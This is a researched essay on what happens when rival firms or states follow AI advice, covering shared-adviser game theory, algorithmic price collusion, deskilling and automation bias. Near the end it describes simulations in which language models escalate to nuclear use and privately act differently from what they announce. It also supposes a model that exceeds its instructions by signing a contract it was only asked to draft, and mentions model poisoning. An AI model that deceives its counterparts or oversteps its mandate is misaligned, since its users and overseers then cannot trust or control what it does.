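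It is easier to test whether a person is really checking. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A regulator could slip ten recommendations with serious mistakes into the manager's queue. If she normally caught half of such mistakes, she would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tests, so a score of zero would be strong evidence that she was signing without checking.

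That method suits an employer, or a regulator with access to the company's systems. Two hostile armies would be very unlikely to let each other plant false recommendations in their command software. The method also tests only how people use the official AI system, so a manager who catches every planted mistake may still consult another one at home about her most important decisions.

### How chess keeps engines out

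Chess shows what it takes to enforce a ban on AI advice. Engines run on an ordinary phone, so every player can get excellent advice and has a strong reason to use it. Tournaments forbid players to take advice from any source during a game, except at special events that allow engines.

Tournament officials enforce this mainly by keeping devices and outside help away from the players. Players may not carry a phone without permission, and officials can search their bags and clothes. Many events also use metal detectors, and some delay the online broadcast of the moves so that nobody outside can analyse the current position and send back a move. At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, according to the French Chess Federation, an accomplice followed a French player's games online and sent an engine's moves to the team's coach, who signalled them to the player by where he stood in the hall.

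Searches don't catch everyone. Igors Rausis, a grandmaster, climbed nearly into the world's top 50 in his late fifties, when most players are getting weaker. In 2019 someone photographed him using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg. The International Chess Federation later banned him for six years and took away his title.

Investigators can also compare a player's moves with an engine's. Good players often find the engine's move by themselves, so investigators look for players who match it far more often than others of their strength do. This works best against someone who cheats on every move. A strong player who consults an engine once or twice a game is much harder to catch, and may need only a hint that a moment is critical, like the hints Poulidis and colleagues gave.

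Calder could try something similar. It has the same AI system as Northway, so it could ask what the system would recommend in Northway's position and see how often Northway does the same. But Calder would have to guess at Northway's costs and contracts, whereas both chess players see the whole board. It would also need to know how often a well-run freight company agrees with the system without consulting it. Chess has decades of games from before engines were strong, and supervised games add more every week. Freight companies keep no such record, and as more of them consult AI, fewer unaided decisions will be available for comparison.

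## What happens when both sides follow AI advice

If Calder can't compete using its own judgement, and can't check whether Northway is following the adviser, it may decide to follow it too. Each company then gets 40 in the original payoff table, assuming they still compete as before. But they now take advice from the same system, which might lead them to raise prices together or pursue the same customers. Two armies in the same position might escalate a dispute further than either wanted.

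### When rivals share an adviser

Game theory usually assumes that players choose independently, which fits poorly when they all take instructions from one AI system. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a large population of clients who meet at random and play the same game. Each client always obeys one of a small number of AI advisers. Each adviser chooses its instructions to maximise its own clients' total payoff, so the advisers are the real players.

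In a game played once, shared advice can change the outcome only if at least one adviser guides clients in more than one role. Suppose hauliers and warehouse owners bargain over fees. If one adviser serves only hauliers and another serves only warehouse owners, the possible outcomes are the same as if everyone decided alone. If one adviser serves both, it has to weigh a haulier's gain against a warehouse owner's loss. An adviser that serves both Northway and Calder faces the same trade-off when they bid for the same contract.

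Shaki and colleagues apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are losses. Two clients who both cooperate lose 2 each, and two who both defect lose 4 each. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 5. Without shared advice, everyone defects and loses 4.

Now suppose one adviser guides 90% of the clients in each role and another guides 10%. Nine times out of ten, a client of the large adviser meets another of its clients, so the adviser is mostly playing against itself. It does best by telling all its clients to cooperate, and they average

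0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3.

The small adviser's clients mostly meet people who have been told to cooperate, so the small adviser does best by telling its clients to defect. They lose nothing in the nine out of ten cases where they meet the other adviser's clients and lose 4 when they meet each other, for an average of −0.4. Everyone does better than the −4 they would get without shared advice, but the small adviser's clients do best.

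A client of the large adviser who disobeyed and defected would also average −0.4. The holdout does better than the follower in this game because the adviser's instructions require each follower to give something up for the others. The large adviser's clients would also gain by switching to the small adviser, but this would leave the small adviser's existing clients worse off. If the small adviser's share grew to 30%, its clients would average −1.2 and the large adviser's clients would average −2.9. Shaki and colleagues keep the shares fixed and leave switching to future work.

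The larger adviser's clients do better when success depends on doing what most people do. In a second game, three clients, such as hauliers choosing between two incompatible booking systems, each pick one of two options, and those in the majority share a prize of 100. Each adviser picks an option at random and tells all its clients to choose it. When the advisers pick different options, the large adviser's clients are usually in the majority. If the large adviser has 90% of the clients and the small one has 10%, the large adviser's clients win about 34.7 on average and the small adviser's win 21.3.

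A medium-sized adviser's clients can also do better than a larger adviser's. In a game with ten players, only a group of exactly four who make the same choice can win the prize. An adviser with four clients can put all of them in a winning group, while an adviser with five has to leave one out. Clients of the four-client adviser average 12.25, compared with just under 10 for clients of the five-client adviser. A company therefore can't assume that the most widely used adviser is the best, even if all advisers are equally clever.

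### When the advisers meet again and again

Advisers that meet repeatedly can also reward and punish each other. Shaki and colleagues prove that if the advisers put enough weight on the future, they can come as close as they like to any achievable set of payoffs that gives each adviser more than the lowest payoff its rivals could force on it. No adviser could then gain more than a very small amount by departing from the arrangement.

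It is hard to find out which adviser has broken the agreement, because advisers can see what people did but not who advised them. Suppose three advisers serve hauliers, warehouse owners and shippers. Each guides 80% of the clients in a different role and 10% in each of the other two. If 1% more hauliers than expected undercut the agreed price, the hauliers' main adviser may be responsible, but either of the others advises enough hauliers to have caused the change.

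The solution is to review one adviser at a time. At random moments that the others can't predict, the adviser under review gives its clients a test instruction that visibly changes their behaviour. The others know how many clients it has, so they know the largest change it could cause alone. If another adviser is cheating often enough to profit, its cheating will probably coincide with a test eventually, and the combined change will be too large for the adviser under review to have caused. The others then clear that adviser and review the next one. If changes happen too often but none is too large, the others conclude that the adviser under review is cheating and punish it for a fixed period.

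The proof shows what advisers could sustain but does not predict what they will do. Two armies' advisers could sustain mutual restraint, but two companies' advisers could equally well sustain a cartel. The proof also requires every adviser to know, at least roughly, the others' shares of clients.

It also requires clients to obey. Shaki and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that people often follow AI advice against their own judgement, including a study in which participants agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases. But people who accept a wrong answer usually don't know it is wrong. If the adviser told Calder to give up a contract to benefit other clients, Calder could see what it was losing and would have good reason to refuse.

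The model fits delegation better than advice. In online advertising, for example, companies set budgets and targets and leave the bidding to a platform that may handle hundreds of billions of auctions a day. One platform can bid on behalf of several companies competing for the same slot.

### Can advice raise prices without an agreement?

Companies that share an adviser might charge more without discussing prices. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, tested how people respond to such advice. They put 129 people into 43 groups of three, and each person ran a firm for 25 rounds, choosing how much to produce. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make.

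In equilibrium, each firm makes 24.75 units and earns about 613 a round. If all three cut production to 16.5 units, the price nearly doubles and each earns about 817. But any one of them could then earn 1,089 by making 33 units, leaving the other two with about 545 each.

Some groups received no advice. In the others, an algorithm calculated each firm's most profitable response to what its rivals had produced in the previous round, then added some random variation. In one condition, participants each received their own recommendation. In another, they all received the average of the three recommendations. In the last, they received individual recommendations that had been lowered by 8.25 units to encourage the group to restrict production. Participants knew whether their advice was individual or shared, but not that some of it was biased.

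The table gives estimates for the final round, calculated from the trends that Rebholz and colleagues fitted to the data.

| Advice | Units per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 435 |
| Identical for all three firms | 27 | 448 |
| Individual | 25 | 591 |
| Individual, biased towards low production | 22 | 700 |

Participants given the biased advice produced significantly less than those in any other condition, even though they couldn't communicate. They earned significantly more than participants given identical advice or none, but their lead over those given unbiased individual advice could be due to chance. The extra profit came from the higher prices their imaginary customers paid.

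Participants moved closer to their advice over time only when it was individual and unbiased, although identical advice might be expected to make coordination easier. Individual recommendations were better suited to each firm, and people may also trust advice more when they know it is for them alone, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no condition in which all three firms received the same biased advice, so it doesn't show whether sharing such advice would have raised prices further.

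All three firms in a group had the same kind of adviser, so there were no holdouts. The arithmetic above suggests that a holdout could have done very well. Advice to restrict production is profitable only if rivals restrict theirs too, and a firm that rejects it can sell more at the higher price. Followers of such advice therefore need their rivals to follow it too, whereas in the usual contest it is the holdouts who need their rivals to hold out.

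### Language models that set production themselves

Firms might end up with high prices even without a biased adviser. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) let language models run competing firms in a similar game. The models chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. They saw the results of earlier rounds but didn't know who their rivals were.

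GPT-4 settled at the equilibrium when it played against a simple program that always made the equilibrium choice, or one that always chose the most profitable response to the previous round. Two copies of GPT-4 did not settle there when they played each other in nine runs of 300 rounds. They sometimes produced only half the equilibrium amount, and average prices ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price.

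One explanation is that the models were bad at finding the most profitable choice. Deshpande and Jacobson argue against this because GPT-4 found that choice when playing against the simple programs, and its investments stayed fairly close to the best level even when its production didn't. This makes incompetence a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the models intended to collude, and the two companies' customers pay the same price in either case.

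In a market of five firms of different sizes, all run by GPT-4, average prices were 12 to 32% above the equilibrium level. The four largest firms restricted production, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium amount and sometimes earned more than twice its equilibrium profit. Prices fell almost to the equilibrium level when Deshpande and Jacobson made the two largest firms, which together held 60% of the market, always choose the most profitable response to the last round. A regulator might therefore need to control only a few firms, provided it knew enough about the market to work out what those firms should do.

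These experiments used GPT-4, an old model, and nobody could overrule it, so the results are evidence about companies that delegate decisions to AI. Managers who received the same recommendations might reject them, particularly if they saw a chance to take a rival's customers.

### Petrol prices and rents

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They couldn't observe which stations had adopted it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Where two or three stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Adoption did not raise margins at stations with no local rival.

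If the software had simply been better at judging how much drivers would pay, a station without rivals should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition once every local station used it, and that a station got little or no advantage from being the only one to adopt it. The software set prices automatically and was much simpler than a modern AI adviser, so the study shows what can happen when rivals delegate one narrow decision.

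RealPage sold software that recommended rents to many large American landlords, using data from their competitors. The landlords could still reject these recommendations. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it had helped landlords raise rents together without having to talk to each other. Rebholz and colleagues describe this as hub-and-spoke collusion, in which a central company coordinates businesses that would otherwise compete.

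In November 2025 the US Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and could train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old. These terms mainly restrict the data RealPage can use, and leave landlords free to follow its advice. Two landlords could still receive similar recommendations based on public data, or from a general AI system that had learned that landlords earn more when they avoid undercutting each other.

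Collusion could remove the two freight companies' reason to agree to stop following AI advice. Suppose that following the same adviser keeps prices high enough to add 15 to each company's payoff. Each then ends with 55 instead of 40, which is more than the 50 each had when neither followed. If a lone holdout still ended with 30, neither company would gain by stopping, whether alone or together, and only their customers would want them to stop.

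### Giving every company the same strategy

Rivals might also receive similar advice about what kind of company to be. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven leading models to choose between two options in each of seven common business dilemmas. The dilemmas included whether a company should offer something distinctive or compete on low cost, and whether it should use technology to replace its workers or to help them.

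Nearly all the models favoured the same side on most of the dilemmas. They favoured distinctive products over low costs, helping workers over replacing them, and long-term results over short-term ones. Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop" and attribute it to training data in which some business ideas sound more appealing than others.

They then ran more than 15,000 trials with ChatGPT that varied the wording of the question, and over 15,000 more that varied the description of the company. Rewording had almost no effect on ChatGPT's preference for distinctive products or for helping workers. It affected answers to the other five dilemmas more, but mostly because ChatGPT was sensitive to which option came first. Describing the company, even in detail, shifted the share of favoured answers by only 11% on average.

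The models' agreement doesn't show that the advice was bad, since most companies might do better by planning for the long term. It is more worrying that the advice changed so little between a technology start-up, a bank and a builder, because a good adviser should sometimes give them different answers.

The researchers didn't test rival companies, but a simple example shows how such advice could hurt them. Suppose customers who want a premium freight service are worth 60 and those who want a cheap one are worth 40. If the adviser tells both Northway and Calder to offer a premium service, they share the 60 and get 30 each, leaving the cheap end of the market to someone else. If Calder ignores the advice and offers a cheap service, both companies do better, with Calder getting 40 and Northway getting 60.

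However, companies that try to be distinctive may do so in different ways. If Northway specialised in refrigerated goods and Calder in furniture, the same general advice would make them less alike. An adviser that knew it was serving both companies could also recommend dividing the market between them to avoid the wasteful overlap, but competition authorities might treat this as another form of collusion.

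### Escalation in simulated crises

When two countries follow AI advice and both escalate a crisis, both can lose, unlike sellers that follow it and both gain by raising prices together. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early test, found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts.

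Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, has since run longer simulations with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the other side couldn't tell that it was an accident.

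In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would hit the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices.

No model surrendered or made even a minimal concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

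In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every game against the other models. In games with one, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of them. Its rivals had sometimes inferred from its earlier restraint that it wouldn't strike. A government that tested an AI adviser only in slow-moving crises might likewise overestimate how cautious the adviser was. However, each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

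When both sides used the same model, how far they escalated varied between games. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. These were single games in different scenarios, so they are weak evidence about which model is safer.

Payne's simulations show that two sides can use the same model without sharing an adviser in the sense of Shaki and colleagues. In their theory, one adviser considers the payoffs to both sides. In the simulations, each copy of the model served only its own country, so it had no more reason to spare its opponent than a different model would have had.

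### Why simulated leaders are weak evidence about advised ones

The models in these simulations made the decisions themselves instead of advising anyone, so no president could reject a recommendation, ask for another option or telephone the other side. In the terms used for Northway and Calder, the simulations tested full delegation by both countries. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

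The scenarios also encouraged aggression. The countries had leaders with set personalities, including one prone to taking risks, and some scenarios included a warning that a model's opportunity might not come again. The rules rewarded winning, and every game had a winner. Using nuclear weapons in the game put no real family or country in danger. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and that models may lack an equivalent.

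The 95% figure is hard to interpret because no humans played the same games. Real leaders have never used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but people playing a game with the same rules might use them far more often than real leaders would. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and made choices that depended heavily on how the scenario was presented. The study doesn't show what the experts would have done with a model advising them.

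The effect of aggressive advice would depend on how often leaders rejected it. Suppose each country's adviser has a 10% chance of recommending a nuclear strike on each turn of a crisis. If both leaders always follow the advice, the chance that at least one strikes within 20 turns is over 98%. The chance falls to about 87% if each leader rejects half of these recommendations, and to about 33% if each rejects nine in ten.

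The example treats every turn as independent. In a real crisis, a leader who refused once to strike might find it easier to refuse again, or might come under more pressure to strike as the situation worsened. To learn which is more likely, researchers could randomly assign AI advisers to neither, one or both of two opposing human teams and record each recommendation the teams rejected.

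## Do groups that follow AI advice keep control of their decisions?

A leader who rejects half of her adviser's recommendations still controls her country's decisions, but after years of relying on the adviser, she may lose the ability to judge which recommendations to reject. That loss is part of *c*, which stands for what a group loses by following. The original payoff table set *c* at 15 only as an illustration. Northway and Calder are worse off as two followers than as two holdouts only if *c* is more than 5. Nobody has measured *c* for a whole company or country, but researchers have studied some of its parts.

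### Why careful users stop checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five ways of using an AI system. The most careful users argue with each answer and accept it only once they can justify it themselves. Others audit answers before using them, develop ideas with the system over several rounds, or check only when a mistake would be serious. The least careful accept any answer that isn't obviously wrong, a practice Hila calls instrumental delegation.

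In Hila's model, people switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Fluent, confident answers raise trust whether or not they are right, and people who don't notice an error have no reason to start checking. He expects people who mainly want to get more done to settle into instrumental delegation, and people who want to understand the answers to go back to checking when they find mistakes.

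Delegating to AI can benefit each user and still harm everyone, because unchecked errors end up in reports and data that other people rely on. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. A user does best by delegating while others check, less well if everyone checks, worse if everyone delegates, and worst as the only one who checks. He assumes this ranking without data to support it. The ranking would be wrong wherever careless users suffer all the harm from their own mistakes.

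Hila also argues that delegation can become locked in. He adapts the economist Brian Arthur's model, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In Hila's version, the benefit of delegating is the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who delegate. Once delegation is widespread, quality falls because errors accumulate and people get worse at spotting them.

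Suppose checked work scores 95 for quality and takes 2.5 hours, or 38 points an hour. Unchecked work takes 2 hours. It scores 90 if everyone else checks, or 45 points an hour, but only 70 if nobody does, or 35 points an hour. Suppose also that people get a bonus for working the same way as everyone else, whether they check or delegate. The table shows what a user gets with a small bonus and a larger one.

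| | Bonus of 5 | Bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone checks | 43 | 48 |
| The only user who delegates | 45 | 45 |
| Everyone delegates | 40 | 45 |
| The only user who checks | 38 | 38 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma if the bonus is 5, but an assurance game if it is 10, because then nobody gains by being the first to delegate.

One of Hila's remedies is open discussion. In a small group, such as a start-up, people who talk about how they use AI take on obligations to each other, and may agree to disclose their use and record where their information came from. Such an agreement could be enough if the bonus is 10, since nobody would gain by breaking it. His other remedy is for institutions to impose audits, penalties and disclosure rules. If the bonus is 5, a penalty of 3 for delegating would make checking the best choice whatever others did. But a rule inside Northway wouldn't bind Calder,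 so Northway could still lose business by being more careful.

Hila doesn't think lock-in is inevitable. A minority of users who insist on understanding or checking the answers could prevent everyone from drifting into delegation.

### Deferring without losing control

Following advice doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill but can still get where they want to go. The paper defines disempowerment as the extent to which people's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deference is a problem only if it leads to one of these.

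How closely a company follows AI advice doesn't show how much control it has lost. If Northway's directors want the highest profit, and dropping their largest customer does increase it, they lose nothing they care about by following the adviser. But if they also want to keep their drivers in work, and the adviser ignored this, the decision doesn't reflect what they want.

The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's Claude assistant from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models rated the conversations and summarised common patterns. The ratings mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, because the researchers usually couldn't see what the person did next.

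Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and actions in 0.018%. Some users, for instance, sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The researchers found no signs of distorted values, but people whose values had shifted might not notice, or might not tell Claude.

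The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Advice about lorry routes is probably closer to software advice, while advice about what kind of company to be involves values. The AI ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the ratings do not reliably separate moderate from severe risk.

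Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons they couldn't identify. Users rated these conversations more positively than average, but ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values. A company that judged its AI adviser by how much the staff liked it might discover a problem only after someone regretted a decision.

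The researchers connect these findings to gradual disempowerment. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams get more done, they could displace people working alone, even if the work no longer reflects the team members' values. Suppose a newspaper's journalists write 10 articles a week without AI and 15 with it, but three of the 15 express views that the journalists wouldn't hold if they thought about them. If readers prefer newspapers with more articles, those that use AI will take over the market, and a fifth of what people read will express views that its writers wouldn't hold on reflection.

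The conversations can't be used to test this argument, because they contain no information about which users outperformed their rivals. They also come from one company's consumer product, so they are weak evidence of how a board or a ministry would use advice.

### Do people lose their skills?

Some of the best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software but still did some procedures without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three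 months after.

The doctors were still using AI for other patients, so the study doesn't show what happens after a hospital withdraws it. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

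| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. By the usual formula, a study needs almost 1,400 procedures per phase to have a good chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%, and neither group did that many. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

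Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no fall in their unassisted detection rates after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve with three years' practice anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

Lost skill does harm only when people work without the AI. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. If the rate in unassisted procedures fell by 6 points, a hospital would still have a higher detection rate overall if it used AI in more than about 29% of procedures. If the gain were only 5 points, it would have to use AI in more than 55%. This is only a rough guide because the two studies took place in different hospitals, but it suggests that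 *c* can be small while the AI is working and large once it stops.

### Automation bias in security decisions

Officials who have kept their skills may still defer to a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested deference to AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, using an identification task set in a security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias, or over-reliance on that advice, appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. If officials behave in the same way, a government that introduces AI advisers quickly could have many staff who know just enough about AI to trust it too much. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

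Experience doesn't fully protect people from automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than a system in real use would have.

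Training in AI may not be enough either. In another trial in the review, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate mistakes reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it didn't measure how much the course helped.

People also defer to human experts. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a person as when they thought it came from AI. Part of *c* might remain even if Calder's directors stopped using AI and hired consultants.

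Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias can leave users unable to meaningfully control a system, and that organisations can reduce it through training and better design and procedures. The American armed forces may not be doing much of this. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep its AI users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior official told the magazine that the pressure to find more targets grows as a war goes on. That would presumably leave less time to check each one.

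Horowitz (2026) is more hopeful in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, where he expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI. He also thinks nuclear powers are less likely to use AI dangerously if they are confident they could still retaliate after being attacked. In the payoff model, a state that fears losing everything to a first strike faces a very large *E*, so it will accept a very large *c*.

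### When the adviser serves someone else

The advice considered so far was at least meant to help, but the company that makes the AI has its own interests. Hila argues that AI companies profit when people use their systems, so they may gain more by making those systems seem trustworthy than by making the answers easy to check.

In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, users liked conversations that could disempower them, which suggests that this incentive is real. It is less clear whether it affects how companies train their models. They also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

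A supplier also gains more power over a follower as the follower becomes more dependent. In the original table, Calder gets 40 when both companies follow and 30 if it alone stops, so a supplier could raise its price by up to 10 before Calder stopped. Once Calder has no planners left, it would lose another 15 by stopping, so the supplier could raise its price by up to 25. Competition between suppliers would keep the price down only if Calder could switch easily.

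A foreign supplier of AI advice could ask a government for political concessions instead of money, and threaten to cut off the service if the government refused. It might also learn the government's plans from officials' questions. It could slant the advice only when two options were almost equally good, so that each recommendation looked reasonable by itself. These are inferences from suppliers' incentives rather than documented cases.

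The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to leave a supplier. According to Defense One, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried that the armed forces would come to depend on a single untrustworthy tool, and that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to deceive its users. The article offers no evidence that anyone had done so. Anthropic was also worried, because it hadn't validated its model for compiling target lists and learned only afterwards that the armed forces had used its tools to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. The Pentagon declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and began replacing them, but military planners were still using them when the article appeared.

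An adviser may also pursue aims that neither its user nor its maker chose. Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that it sometimes goes beyond its instructions, for example by signing a contract it was only asked to draft.

A model like this is more dangerous when a group lets it make decisions, because a model that can only make recommendations still has to persuade someone to act. A group that follows its advice would struggle to discover such a tendency by reading recommendations about lorry routes, so the group depends on the maker to test for it and withhold the model if the tests find it. A maker with strong competitors might be tempted to release the model anyway.

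### What it costs to keep the option of stopping

Calder can follow its adviser and still prepare to do without it. For example, its planners could work without AI one week in ten. In the version of the game with proportional costs, this practice lowers Calder's payoff from 40 to 39 and raises Northway's from 40 to 42. In return, Calder avoids losing 15 if it has to stop using AI. If these are yearly payoffs, practice is worthwhile when the chance of having to do without AI for a year is more than about 7%.

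One week in ten may not be enough practice, though. The Polish doctors did 648 unassisted procedures in the three months after AI was introduced, about 34 each, and their detection rate still fell.

Trial periods without AI can also show whether people have kept their skills. Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit how well doctors perform unassisted and record how often they overrule the AI, although he says researchers still have to validate these measures. The Norwegian trial shows how many cases such an audit needs, even for a routine task. A company makes a decision like dropping its largest customer perhaps once, so a trial period could show whether Northway's directors were still able to make that decision without AI, but not whether they would make it well.

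Calder could also pay for a second adviser from a different maker. Suppose each adviser gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 9.5% of questions and give the same wrong answer to only 0.25%. Managers could concentrate on the disagreements, which would delay about one decision in ten. Calder could also switch to the second adviser if its main supplier raised prices. But two advisers trained on similar data would make many of the same mistakes, and a second adviser would not help Calder's staff remember how to plan without AI.

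Letting people make the final decision may put a group at a greater disadvantage than any of these measures. Sánchez reviews a trial with 50 doctors in which those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial had only six cases, and real patients are more complicated. But if the same gap held in business, a company that left the final decision to its staff would be far behind a rival that accepted the AI's answers.

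Northway and Calder would lose nothing by practising without AI if they did it at the same time. If both worked without AI one week in ten, each would get 41 instead of 40. Each would still gain by secretly using AI in those weeks, but a rival or regulator could watch for cheating more closely in five agreed weeks than throughout the year.
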